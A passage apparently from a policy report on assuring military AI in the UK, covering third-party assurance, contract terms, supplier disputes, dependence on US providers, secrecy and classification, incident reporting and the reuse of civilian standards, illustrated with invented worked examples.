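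There is little sign that anyone has adopted the whole framework. The government lists it in its portfolio of assurance techniques, but the entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, names no agency that uses it. The entry also says that the method needs considerable staff capacity and depends on suppliers who may be reluctant to share information. Two years after the framework appeared, Karner and colleagues found national security organisations using model cards, standard question sets and ethics panels. They also described Bailo, a repository from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ in which every model card goes through a technical review and a policy review. Bailo is older than the framework, which drew on it, so the use of Bailo is not evidence that the framework has been adopted.

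### Who does the checking

Third-party assurance is assurance by a body that neither develops nor uses the system. In 15 interviews between August and October 2025, Karner and colleagues found that organisations wanted it mainly because they were short of skills, money and time. Outside firms also have specialist tools, such as scanners that search models for vulnerabilities, and can test suppliers' claims independently. Several interviewees called outside help "critical" to defence, and some thought it would be cheaper in the short term than building test facilities.

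Both sides of the market face barriers. Assurance firms often cannot see the training data or learn how the customer will use a system, and many concentrate on the most advanced models, although defence has to check a much wider range. Interviewees found JSP 936 useful for starting conversations but wanted more detail, because firms cannot test against an unspecified standard. Small firms struggle with short contracts and uncertain funding.

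Some customers assume that anything they buy has already been assured. Others, in one interviewee's words, see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Much of the funding for autonomy in defence was not due until 2027. The need for security clearance narrows the choice of firms. One interviewee would not trust a process that took place entirely outside "Crown control".

| Approach | Strengths | Weaknesses | Example |
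|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Suits the organisation and builds its expertise | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one team | The intelligence agencies' core processes |
| Third-party | Available quickly, with a variety of methods | Uneven quality without certification, and the customer learns less | Accuracy tests of police facial recognition |
| Mixed | Officials keep control of the standard while companies do much of the work | Users may not trust the outside firms | An official's proposal that government set the thresholds, companies test against them and government validate the result |

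The police example also shows that an assurer can use subcontractors. Police asked the National Physical Laboratory to run the tests, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

The mixed approach probably suits the MOD best because validating a result takes far less work than producing it. Suppose an outside firm reports that the drone software mislabels 1 per cent of vehicles. The MOD could test the software on 100 vehicles of its own and investigate if it found four or more errors. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the test would trigger an investigation 99 per cent of the time. If the firm were right, the chance of a false alarm would be only 2 per cent. However, a true rate of 3 per cent would trigger an investigation only about a third of the time, so a test this small can catch gross mistakes but would often miss modest exaggeration.

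The study's fifteen interviews can identify barriers, but they cannot show how common each one is or which costs the most. Some interviewees sell assurance, and the claim that outsourcing would move the costs and risks of hiring and training staff from government to industry rests on one interview with an industry participant. The study was meant to help the market grow, so its list of benefits is more ideas to test than proof that outside assurance works better.

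Customers also have no established way to tell a good assurer from a bad one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is developing a professional certification scheme and has an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. CSIS proposes that a civilian certificate count as prequalification for defence work, with extra requirements, and that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum evidence needed for each of the five risk ratings. CSIS also wants the MOD to hire assurers under contracts separate from the one for the product. This would remove a conflict of interest, since an assurer that depends on the supplier for its next job has a reason to be lenient.

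### What a contract can secure

One interviewee told Powell and Oswald that "contract is king". The MOD's standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents but, according to CSIS, do not properly cover training data, test data or a model's weights (the numbers it has learned). Without rights to these, the MOD may be licensed to use the drone software but unable to retrain it or move it to another supplier.

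CSIS recommends standard clauses that give the MOD specified rights over each of these. A neutral third party would hold copies in escrow in case the supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would also have to provide tools for moving to a competitor, and disclose which outside models they use and in which countries the computing takes place. Standard clauses matter more now that the MOD buys faster, because its teams have little time to negotiate unusual terms. A procurement route that opened in April 2026 allows three months for software and AI, whereas contracts worth over £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average.

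A clause on updates to the drone software, invented here as an example, could read: "The supplier must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, with a copy of the new version and a record of its training data. The old version stays in service until the MOD accepts the new one."

The supplier announces an update that finds more tanks under netting. The MOD runs both versions on footage of 1,000 civilian vehicles that the supplier has never seen. Both versions wrongly mark the same 12 as military. The old version wrongly marks 8 others and the new one 28 others, so the error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 800 tests. The testers then find in the training record that the supplier added thousands of pictures of armed pick-ups but hardly any of ordinary ones. They can ask the supplier for a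 better balance while the analysts keep using the old version.

If the contract required only notice of an update, the MOD would have to rely on the supplier's own figures. The clause still cannot reveal a fault that the test footage does not expose, and the training record may be incomplete. Powell and Oswald therefore suggest a right to audits and spot-checks, including by an independent body. They also want suppliers to keep dated copies of a system, so that investigators can examine the version that was running when something went wrong.

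CSIS would let routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions, skip the full retest. That is sensible in principle, because fully retesting every update could leave troops with an outdated model. But the update in the example would probably count as routine, and it doubled the false alarms. It would be safer to run a short comparison like this one for every update and use the result to decide whether to run the full tests. CSIS also wants contracts to fund monitoring and retraining from the start, and to name the person who decides when to retrain.

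A team that leaves such terms out may find it hard to add them later. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* points out that public procurement rules often limit changes to a contract after its award.

### Disputes over permitted use

A customer can have full access to a model and still disagree with the supplier about how it may be used. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, reached a crisis in February 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

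The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

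techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest opinion piece, calls the dispute an assurance failure. Anthropic held that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the government disagreed, and the two had no shared way to settle the matter. Independent tests could have narrowed that part of the dispute by showing how often Claude makes mistakes in a given task. But they could not have settled how many mistakes are acceptable in a weapon, or whether a government should carry out mass surveillance. A contract therefore needs to list permitted uses, and specify who resolves disagreements and how long the service continues in the meantime.

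Disagreements can also develop slowly. Hogan Lovells describes programmes that gradually add users and data sources, where the customer wants flexibility and the supplier worries that use is moving beyond the original limits. The Army's drone software went from sorting old footage to suggesting targets within a year. A company that had agreed to sort footage might have refused to suggest targets, and the headquarters would have discovered this after coming to depend on the software.

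### The "kill switch" and dependence on America

A supplier's government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the United States ended foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first effective use of what some had called a "kill switch". America's allies arrived at the G7 summit unsettled, according to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Bennett School (2025) had pointed out the previous October that American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud companies' terms all allow access to be cut off.

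The effect depends on where the model runs. A model on an American company's servers can stop working at once. A copy on the MOD's own computers would keep working but might get no more updates, in which case it would become less accurate as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage.

Several researchers think Britain can manage this risk. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that the country can develop military AI without giving up its autonomy or the American alliance. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend running advanced models locally, covering the risk of losing access in procurement terms, and negotiating guarantees between governments. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological chokepoints* recommends "managed dependence" where a country has few options, meaning that its government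 relies less on any one supplier and protects its most sensitive uses, but does not try to copy everything it buys.

A headquarters can work out how many staff it would need if it lost access to an AI model. Suppose it uses an American language model to summarise 600 reports a day and loses access for 19 days, as long as the June cut-off lasted. If staff need ten minutes to summarise each report, the work takes 100 hours a day, which requires 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If a weaker model on the MOD's own computers halved the time, seven people would be enough. A large headquarters could probably find seven people for three weeks, provided it had installed the weaker model and practised using it beforehand.

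Others doubt that such measures are enough. A House of Commons committee warned that Britain might be unable to rely even on friendly countries for technology, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026). The MOD can run a model locally only if the supplier agrees to hand over a copy. A guarantee between governments might also fail when Britain needed it most, because the US government could put its own security first.

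In RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025), Justin Bronk estimates that complete military independence from the United States would probably take "a decade of vast investment". Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) says that countries pursuing self-reliance may build incompatible systems, which would make it harder for allies to fight together. The UK has so far taken a middle course. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), the UK has no explicit strategy of digital sovereignty, but develops its own capabilities in areas such as AI while working with other countries.

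Reliance looks manageable for a narrow tool such as the vehicle detector, if the MOD holds a copy and the right to retrain it, and for office work that staff can take over. The sceptics have the better case where a time-critical operation depends on a model that only the supplier can run. More testing would not help there, because it cannot prevent someone from switching the model off.

### AI from allies

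An ally may share its AI without any contract that gives the MOD a right to inspect it. Before the UK uses AI or related data from another country, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) must be satisfied that it meets the MOD's 2022 policy on responsible AI. Staff closer to the project can make this check, which includes a statement of AI ethics assurance, on the RAISO's behalf. The duty is weaker when the UK shares its own AI. The RAISO "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that the ally would use it in line with the policy. The difference makes sense because the MOD can refuse to use a foreign system but has little control over a British one once an ally has it.

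The rules are less clear when an ally shares only the results. Suppose an American headquarters sends a British one a list of 40 possible targets suggested by its AI. The Ministry of Defence recognises that allies may share the outputs of AI, but its compulsory check refers only to "AI and/or related data". A commander could not wait for a full set of documents during a battle, so the British staff would need to have formed a view of the system beforehand.

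They could do so in joint exercises. If they checked 400 earlier suggestions against their own sources and found 24 wrong, the true error rate for similar targets would probably be between about 4 and 9 per cent. They would also need to know how old the information behind each target was, because an outdated record reportedly contributed to the Minab school strike.

A common standard could reduce this work. The MOD describes NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI as closely aligned with the British ones. In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began to develop a certification standard, aiming to turn the principles into practical checks by the end of that year. The board was still working on the standard in November 2024, when the MOD published JSP 936 and promised to take account of the results in later versions.

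A finished standard could save each ally from repeating the same basic checks on documents, data and human control. The British RAISO would still have to check which uses and conditions a certificate covered. For example, a detector certified for use in a Spanish summer would need new tests before a British brigade relied on it in Estonian snow.

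## What security rules keep from being shared, and what still gets out

Suppose the Army tests its vehicle-spotting software in northern Norway with a thermal camera. The model misses 5 per cent of vehicles in clear weather but 45 per cent in wet snow. The engineers find that the model relies on the warm patch over a vehicle's engine, and wet snow sticks to the bonnet and hides it. Earlier trials had taken place in dry snow, which blows off. This example and its figures are invented.

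A civilian engineer in Scotland is designing a driverless snowplough for an airport. It uses a similar camera to avoid parked vehicles, and its detector has the same weakness. In 300 test passes, she would expect about 15 misses even without the weakness. If only six of the passes are in wet snow, the weakness adds two or three more, which she would probably put down to chance.

If someone told her to try wet snow, 20 passes would be enough to reveal the problem. At a miss rate of 45 per cent, she would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing at least four misses, compared with less than 2 per cent at the usual rate. She needs only one sentence from the Army's trial report, and that sentence can leave out the figures, the place and the name of the system.

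### From the trial report to the airport

The report first gets one of the government's three security classifications, usually chosen by the person who wrote it. OFFICIAL covers most everyday work, SECRET covers information that could seriously damage military capability or operations if an enemy obtained it, and TOP SECRET covers the most serious cases. A report that names a system and the weather in which it misses nearly half of all vehicles could well be SECRET. The whole document takes the level of its most sensitive part, so the harmless sentence about snow gets the same protection as the drone's flying height.

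People with the right clearance still need a reason to see the report, a rule known as need-to-know. A Navy team that uses the same type of camera might have a good reason, but it can't ask for a report it has never heard of.

Under JSP 936, a model built with classified data must take at least the classification of that data. The Ministry of Defence also requires developers to consider a higher classification, because items of data can reveal more together than they do separately. For example, 40,000 training images might each be OFFICIAL, but together they could show which enemy vehicles the Army can recognise and which it has never filmed.

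A technical reason for this rule is that models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have recovered recognisable pictures and passages of text from some of them. Under the rule, a public model trained further on one folder of SECRET images becomes at least SECRET. Deleting the folder afterwards does not lower the classification, because the model has already learned from it. The team would have to go back to the public model and train it again without the folder.

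This rule covers models but not the lessons people learn from testing them. However, JSP 936 also requires a model's known errors and weaknesses to accompany it, so that the next user understands the risk. The record of the wet-snow failure will therefore probably be stored with the model on a secret network. Anyone who reuses the model will get the record, but nobody else will unless someone writes a separate version.

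A scientist from the trial might meet the snowplough engineer at a conference and want to warn her. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants, members of the armed forces and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure of defence information without lawful authority. Damage includes making the forces less able to do their job, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence depends on the damage, whatever the document's marking, so one general sentence about snow might not be an offence. But the scientist couldn't be sure a court would agree, and could lose their job and security clearance even without a court case.

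The engineer cannot solve this by applying for security clearance herself, because an organisation has to sponsor her for a particular role. A company also needs approval for its premises before it can keep SECRET material there. Even with clearance and approved premises, she would need a defence reason to read the report, and clearing an airport runway is unlikely to count.

The company that built the Army's model may object too, since Powell and Oswald found that suppliers often guard their trade secrets. It might also fear that a competitor would use the 45 per cent figure in a sales presentation. If its contract with the MOD treats test results as confidential, the MOD would need its consent to publish them.

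### Asking under the Freedom of Information Act

The engineer could send the MOD a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives anyone a right to recorded information that a public authority holds. Several exemptions might apply to the trial report:

- Section 26 covers information likely to harm the defence of the country or the capability, effectiveness or security of its forces.
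- Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 27 covers harm to international relations, and information that another state gave in confidence, such as Norwegian footage.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and harm to commercial interests.

For all of these except confidential material that falls under a separate rule, officials must weigh the public interest in release against the case for secrecy. They can also release part of a document. Section 23, which protects information from or about the intelligence agencies, requires no such weighing. All the exemptions allow officials to refuse a request, but none of them forbids the MOD to publish.

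According to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*, a trade publication asked the MOD five questions about the AI that was helping to analyse submissions to the Strategic Defence Review, and the review's secretariat withheld answers to three. It cited the exemptions in sections 26 and 43, and in section 22, which covers information that an authority already plans to publish. It argued that naming the program would be likely to prejudice strategy development and operational capability.

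This argument has some merit, because anyone who knew which program would read the submissions could look up its weaknesses and write a submission to exploit them. But the reply revealed that the AI was separate from other networks, which makes an attack less dangerous. The name would also have let outsiders look up the program's published error rates and judge whether it suited the task.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, an authority does not have to create information it lacks. The obstacle to the request about AI in MOD policy documents, which Thomas reported in November 2026, was the lack of a central record, not secrecy. The Act still applies to the documents themselves, and the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* guidance confirms that it covers AI-generated information that an authority has recorded and holds.

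A government department can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time, and searching those documents one by one would soon exceed that limit. If the MOD had 5,000 policy documents and staff needed two minutes to check each for a statement that AI had helped to write it, the work would take 167 hours. With a central register, staff could answer the same question in minutes.

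Anyone making a request also has to know what to ask for. The snowplough engineer doesn't know that a trial took place in Norway or that wet snow matters, and knowing enough to write a good request would already give her most of the answer.

### Export controls and AUKUS

If the engineer worked in Finland, export controls could also apply. British controls cover technical information as well as equipment, and emailing a controlled file to someone abroad counts as an export. A general sentence about snow is probably outside the controls, but sharing the model or the detailed settings of a military camera could need a licence. American rules can also restrict sharing within Britain. If the trial report contains controlled American data, the MOD may need the US government's permission before passing that data to anyone else.

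Since September 2024, the AUKUS defence partnership has allowed approved organisations in Australia, the UK and the United States to exchange much of their defence technology without a separate licence for each transfer. Some sensitive technologies are excluded.

This exemption from licensing helps a British laboratory compare test results with an Australian one, but it does not help the Norwegian forces who took part in the trial or an airport supplier that has not joined the group of approved organisations. It also does not change the report's classification or give anyone a need to know.

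### Law, policy and habit

| Barrier | What it prevents in the example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Official Secrets Act | The scientist making a damaging disclosure without permission | Law |
| Export controls | The MOD or supplier sending controlled details abroad without a licence | Law |
| Information exemptions | The engineer insisting on seeing the whole report | Law, which permits refusal but does not require it |
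| Supplier's confidentiality | The MOD publishing the supplier's secrets without consent | Contract, which courts can enforce |
| Classification, need-to-know and clearance | The engineer reading the report | Policy |
| JSP 936's rule on models | The team giving the model a lower classification than its data | Policy |
| Cautious marking, and no shorter version | The harmless sentence leaving the secret report | Habit |

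No law or policy in the table stops the MOD from deciding to release the sentence about snow. The law mainly stops individuals from releasing it on their own authority. The last row may therefore matter most, since the sentence will stay in the report if nobody has the job of extracting it for release.

Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious. They may be investigated for releasing a damaging fact, but if they withhold a useful one, they will probably never hear about an accident it could have prevented. JSP 936 also requires staff to consult the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit before communicating externally about ethically sensitive work. But it requires teams to communicate evidence of ethical development with "as much transparency as possible" within security constraints. Teams that have good reasons not to show everything should find another way to give people enough understanding.

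### What an enemy could do with the lesson

Secrecy can save lives in this example. Suppose wet snow falls in one hour out of ten. An enemy who doesn't know about the weakness moves vehicles in all weathers, and the software misses about 9 per cent of them. An enemy who reads the figure in a published report can wait for wet snow, when the software misses 45 per cent, five times the share. The airport doesn't face this danger, because publishing a report doesn't affect the weather.

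The harm from sharing a lesson depends on the details included. An enemy would learn little from the general lesson that covering a warm engine helps to hide it from a thermal camera, because armies have long known this. It would learn a great deal from the system's name, its miss rate and the date of its next deployment. Small details can also combine to identify a system. If the British Army has only one drone with a thermal detector, an article about "a detector on a military drone" would effectively identify it.

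The danger of publishing a flaw falls once the engineers have fixed it and every user has the new version. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Fixing a model may take longer, because the team has to collect footage of wet snow and may have to wait until next winter. Allies might also still be using the old version.

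### What secrecy costs

The harm from not sharing lessons starts inside the MOD. Suppose six teams use similar cameras with the same problem, and each team has an even chance of finding it in its own trials. The chance that at least one team finds it is 98 per cent. But if the teams do not share their findings, an average of three will put their systems into service without knowing about the problem.

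Karner and colleagues found that outside assurers often cannot see a model's training data or learn how the customer will use the model. An assurer who does not know that a drone will fly in a Norwegian winter may test it thoroughly on dry roads and write an accurate report that is of no use to the customer.

Members of Parliament get less information than the assurers. The Intelligence and Security Committee has statutory powers to obtain secret material about the intelligence agencies, though ministers can refuse some requests. The Defence Committee, which scrutinises the armed forces, has no equivalent powers. It can hear evidence in private, but it relies on the MOD's co-operation and may not know which systems to ask about.

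In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) gives secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards as reasons to worry about human control. Secrecy makes the other two harder to judge, because an outsider cannot tell a project with weak safeguards from one whose good safeguards are classified. Secrecy can also hurt the MOD. If the Army's targeting network has improved accuracy, the MOD cannot convince a sceptic without releasing some figures.

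### How defence reports accidents

Defence already has a system for learning from accidents. Staff report accidents and near misses, and the Defence Accident Investigation Branch, part of the Defence Safety Authority, investigates serious ones across the armed forces. After a death or another grave accident, the head of the authority can convene a Service Inquiry to find the causes and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. The MOD publishes the inquiry reports with some passages removed, but the public sees far less of the branch's smaller investigations.

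The published reports can describe failures involving automation openly. In June 2018 a Watchkeeper, an uncrewed Army surveillance aircraft, touched down in west Wales, but its computer did not register the landing. The aircraft ran off the runway and automatically began to climb away. Its operator thought it was still on the ground and cut the engine, so it crashed into trees. The software followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning, but a civilian company whose drones land themselves could learn from how the computer's error and the operator's combined to cause the crash. The Nimrod review is an older example of how much defence can publish about its own mistakes.

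The wet-snow failure would not enter this system, because nobody was hurt and it happened in a test. A false target that an analyst correctly rejects would probably not enter it either. A team needs to count small failures like these to find out how often its software goes wrong.

There appears to be no defence-wide public channel for AI failures. The published part of JSP 936 requires each team to monitor its own system but does not set up a central log of AI incidents. In its 2025 report on the Responsible AI Senior Officers, the Ministry of Defence praised early examples of working-level officers who report AI incidents, mitigate risks and pass on guidance in their units. It compared them to existing safety programmes, but did not say how many such officers or incidents there were, or who compares reports from different organisations.

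Staff can still report an AI failure as a safety matter if it could have injured someone, or as a security matter if an attacker caused it. Otherwise, the best way to share it may be the trial report, which has a limited readership.

### Comparison with civil aviation

In British civil aviation, the law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and manufacturers to report certain kinds of incident, normally within 72 hours. It also limits the use of these reports to punish the people who made them, except in cases such as gross negligence. The Civil Aviation Authority collects the reports and looks for patterns. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates accidents and serious incidents and publishes its findings. When an investigation reveals a dangerous part, the Authority can order every operator of that type of aircraft to inspect or replace the part.

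Much of this would work in secret. The MOD could require AI teams to report defined failures within three days, protect the people who report them, and give one cleared group access to all the reports. That group would notice if the Army and the Navy had both met the same problem in snow, and could warn every military user of the camera without telling the public. Civil aviation also depends on some confidentiality, because pilots may not report a problem if they expect the report to appear in the newspapers.

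Other features need openness. A published investigation lets rival manufacturers learn from the accident, outside experts challenge the explanation, and passengers see whether the regulator acted. If investigators in a closed system get a cause wrong, fewer people can notice the mistake.

The two systems overlap in one area, near misses between aircraft. The UK Airprox Board, which the civil and military aviation regulators fund jointly, examines near misses involving civilian and military aircraft and publishes reports that do not name the pilots. Both sides gain directly from taking part because their pilots share the same airspace. The MOD has less to gain from warning an airport about snow, unless it expects warnings in return.

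### What the public can read

JSP 936 is itself an example of partial release. To make it public, the Ministry of Defence replaced direct references to some internal documents with the words "extant internal policy". JSP 936 states that this "does not materially impact on the content", which is true in most of the nine places. One exception concerns people whose well-being AI may affect. JSP 936 requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" for them, as set out in an internal policy that it does not name, so readers outside the ministry cannot learn from it how to complain.

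Part 2, the guidance, was still not public in November 2025. The *JSP 936* page on AI Knowledge Tree, a training site produced with Dstl, advised readers who wanted it to contact their MOD or Dstl partner, but said this might change. The site's training cards refer to the contents of Part 2 throughout, so the public can learn some of its ideas second-hand. But a new supplier without a partner inside defence cannot read the guidance that its first customer may expect it to follow.

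The November 2024 cover note to JSP 936 listed other material that the MOD had shared internally, including questions for assurers, a framework for managing ethical risk and a collection of good-practice cases. Some of this has probably stayed internal because it was unfinished. A list of questions for assurers reveals little about any weapon, and publishing it would help address the complaint that outside firms cannot test against an unspecified standard. The Defence AI Centre has already moved in this direction by including a model card template in its 2026 handbook.

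The Ministry of Defence (MOD) can release some criticism of defence AI policy, as the minutes of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel show. The minutes of the December 2025 meeting name most attendees but do not attribute comments to individuals. They record that panel members thought the Strategic Defence Review had missed an opportunity by giving too little attention to the MOD's part in shaping laws and norms on military AI. Members also wanted the MOD's updated policy to cover AI agents and the risks of not using AI. The minutes contain no test results, so readers cannot use them to judge any system.

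Software can be shared more fully than documents. Bailo, GCHQ's repository for model cards, is open-source, and Powell and Oswald cite its public GitHub page. A hospital or bank could install it to manage reviews of its own models, but it would not get GCHQ's model cards, and so would get no evidence of which mistakes the reviews catch.

Dstl has also published a short introduction to assurance in its series of "Biscuit Books". The Ministry of Defence (MOD) recommends the book and says that a lack of assurance can lead people to use a system too soon, while it is unsafe, or too late, after they have missed its benefits. The MOD mainly withholds evidence about particular systems, such as test results, legal reviews and the annual assurance statements behind its public summary. Some facts also get out by accident or through journalists, as the slides about the Digital Targeting Web did.

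### The transparency standard

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires government departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. The duty starts when a tool reaches its pilot stage. The MOD was among the first departments it applied to.

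The policy defines the public as any individuals or groups, whatever their nationality or location. On a literal reading, this includes villagers abroad whose vans appear on a list of possible targets. The scheme would cover the targeting version of the Army's software but not the archive version, because that only helps trainers to find clips. The policy was probably written with visa and benefit decisions in mind. The MOD appears not to have published a record for any targeting tool.

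Even if a targeting tool is within the scheme, the MOD can withhold much of the record. Under the policy, officials should publish what they would release if someone made a freedom of information request for the full version, and remove or generalise the rest. If they could not confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing, though this is expected to be unusual. One of the policy's examples uses the defence exemption to withhold training data details that could help someone evade a tool.

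A record of the Army's detector could describe the detector's purpose, the human check and the kinds of test it had passed, but leave out its miss rate in snow. That would give MPs a starting point for questions. Current guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, lets departments meet the commitment by showing how they plan to publish a record, so a missing record does not prove that a department has broken the rules.

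The Ministry of Defence's published record *MOD Textio* covers a much less sensitive subject, a commercial tool that helps recruiters improve job adverts, for example by finding unexplained acronyms. The record names the supplier and the official responsible. But the MOD said in a written answer in January 2025 that it was "not privy to the specific programming of the software" (UK Parliament, 2025). The limit on openness in this case was commercial, and it applied to the MOD as well as the public.

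GOV.UK had 155 transparency records from all public bodies in June 2026, according to its *Document type* page. That total does not show how complete the MOD's records are, because there is no public list of all its AI tools to compare them with.

### Ways to share part of a lesson

The MOD has several ways to help the snowplough engineer without giving her the trial report:

| Remedy | What reaches her | What she loses |
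|---|---|---|
| Method without results | Advice to test thermal detectors separately in wet and dry snow | Any sign that the problem is real or serious |
| Sanitised case | The cause, which is snow hiding the warm engine | The figures, and any means of checking the story |
| Synthetic data | Artificial snow scenes on which to test her detector | Confidence that real snow has the same effect |
| Cleared intermediary | Advice on her design from someone who has read the report | The reasons for the advice |
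| Joint laboratory | Experience with the problem, and approved results | Freedom to publish, or any access if she lacks clearance |

Sharing only the method works well here because she can run the test herself. However, a test for wet snow hints at a weakness in wet snow. The MOD could hide the hint in a list of 40 weather conditions, but at 20 passes for each condition, she would need 800 passes instead of 20 and might decide that the list was too long to test.

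An engineer elsewhere could learn from a sanitised case why a detector fails and judge whether her own camera is at risk. The ethics panel suggested that the MOD use case studies to show how it applies its principles and which trade-offs it makes. These would be more useful if they included failures, since other engineers could learn most from those. However, outsiders could not check the cases, and the MOD might remove embarrassing details along with the dangerous ones.

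Invented cases avoid the secrecy problem. Powell and Oswald used hypothetical examples to explain their framework, and recommended that national security bodies develop model assurance cases for uses such as intelligence analysis. An invented case can teach an engineer how to build an assurance argument, but it cannot show that the argument would have caught a real fault.

If developers train an image generator on SECRET footage, the generator is itself at least SECRET under JSP 936, and its synthetic images might reproduce parts of real scenes. A safer approach is to add simulated snow to public photographs of ordinary cars. The MOD's engineers could run the Army's detector on these images in private and check that it fails much as it did in Norway. They could then publish the images, mixed with scenes of other weather, without publishing the test result.

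Cleared intermediaries can give more specific help. An expert from a national laboratory could read the trial report, look at the snowplough's design and recommend 20 passes in wet snow. The MOD would have to authorise the advice, since even a hint could disclose something. The engineer would also have to persuade her manager to pay for a test that nobody could fully explain. The intermediary's good record would help, but she couldn't check it if most of the earlier advice was secret too.

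Research centres already share some lessons by publishing officials' concerns without naming the officials. Readers learned from Powell and Oswald's interviews that the origin of training data was a serious problem, but not which systems it had affected.

A joint laboratory lets more lessons reach civilian sectors, because civilian and government researchers work on the same problem. The UK set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024 to bring together government bodies, including GCHQ and Dstl, with universities and industry. Researchers who have seen a model fail will design better tests afterwards, even if they are never allowed to describe the failure. Small companies without cleared staff gain much less, and someone has to review results before they leave a secure site. The Ministry of Defence also brings in lessons from outside. It has used its AI Expert Group, a community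 of people from industry and universities, to share examples of civilian AI governance with its senior officers.

All of these remedies would take less work if the team wrote the shareable version along with the trial report, while its engineers still remembered which details were sensitive. American intelligence agencies do something similar with a "tear line", below which a secret report repeats its main point in a form that more people may read. A security officer would check the text and could set a date for releasing more. For the trial in Norway, the shareable version might read: "Thermal detectors that work well in dry snow can still miss vehicles covered in wet snow, so they should be tested in both."

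## Carrying civilian assurance methods into defence: how it is done and whether it works

Secrecy limits what the MOD can share with civilian engineers, but it does little to stop the MOD from using their methods. Anyone can buy a civilian standard, and much civilian research on AI safety is public. MOD policy is to adopt civilian standards where possible and to use military ones for the "military delta", meaning the ways in which military conditions or requirements differ from civilian ones. A driverless Army truck could therefore follow civilian standards for its brakes and wiring, and military standards for jamming and for carrying ammunition.

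JSP 936 also draws on rules from civilian government. The Ministry of Defence aligned it with the Technology Code of Practice, the government's guidelines on designing, building and buying technology. Its list of related policies includes that code and the government's Data Ethics Framework, alongside sixteen JSPs. The ministry has promised to keep the policy up to date with "industry best practices".

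Borrowing civilian standards saves the MOD from writing its own version of everything, but someone has to identify every relevant difference between civilian and defence use. A team that overlooks a difference will apply a civilian standard where it does not fit, even though the paperwork looks complete.

### Methods, standards and results

Defence can borrow a method, a standard or a body of test results, and some of these are much easier to reuse than others.

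A method is a procedure for producing or organising evidence, such as AMLAS, which was developed at the University of York for arguing that a learned model is safe. Methods are the easiest to reuse because they consist largely of questions. An engineer can ask what a camera might fail to see both in a quarry and on a battlefield, but would expect different answers.

A standard written for one use may rest on assumptions that don't suit another. A 2026 review for ONR, the nuclear regulator, lists several international documents on AI. One, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a military headquarters could apply most of it much as a bank would. Another, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and a team using it for a vehicle that carries ammunition across fields would have to check each requirement against that use.

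Test results describe one version of a system in particular conditions. Some remain valid in military use. For example, painting a truck green does not change how its brake computer behaves. But a detector that has been exposed only to workers in bright vests may well miss soldiers in camouflage.

A supplier who calls a product "proven in civilian use" could mean that its developers followed a good method, that it meets a standard, or that it has worked well for three years, so the Army needs to ask which. Only the record of use is direct evidence of performance, and that record may come from conditions unlike those in which the Army would use the product.

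### How a team carries evidence across

Suppose the Army wants to buy a driverless truck that has carried stone in British quarries for three years. The example and its figures are invented.

The team begins by listing the conditions in the truck's civilian operational design domain. It can use the headings in PAS 1883, a British specification for automated road vehicles: scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as light, weather and smoke) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The supplier can fill in most of the list, but should work from test and accident records.

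Next, the team notes what differs in military use. Soldiers need to take part, because quarry engineers may not know that troops near the front often drive without headlights. The same word can also refer to different conditions, since "night" in a quarry may mean working under bright floodlights.

For each line of the list, the team then decides whether the existing evidence still holds, and records why. It tests whatever remains.

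| Subject | In the quarry | In military use | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Full load on wet and dry gravel | The same load and surface | It holds, after a few runs to check |
| Visibility | Day and night, no smoke | Day, night and smoke | Day and night results may hold, but smoke needs new tests |
| People nearby | Staff in bright vests | Soldiers in camouflage, civilians, casualties | It does not hold for most of these people |
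| Navigation | Reliable satellite signals | Jammed or false signals | It does not hold |
| Interference | A fence and a night guard | An enemy who may ambush or capture the truck | It does not hold |
| Software changes | The supplier's records | The same supplier and process | The records hold if they cover the Army's version |

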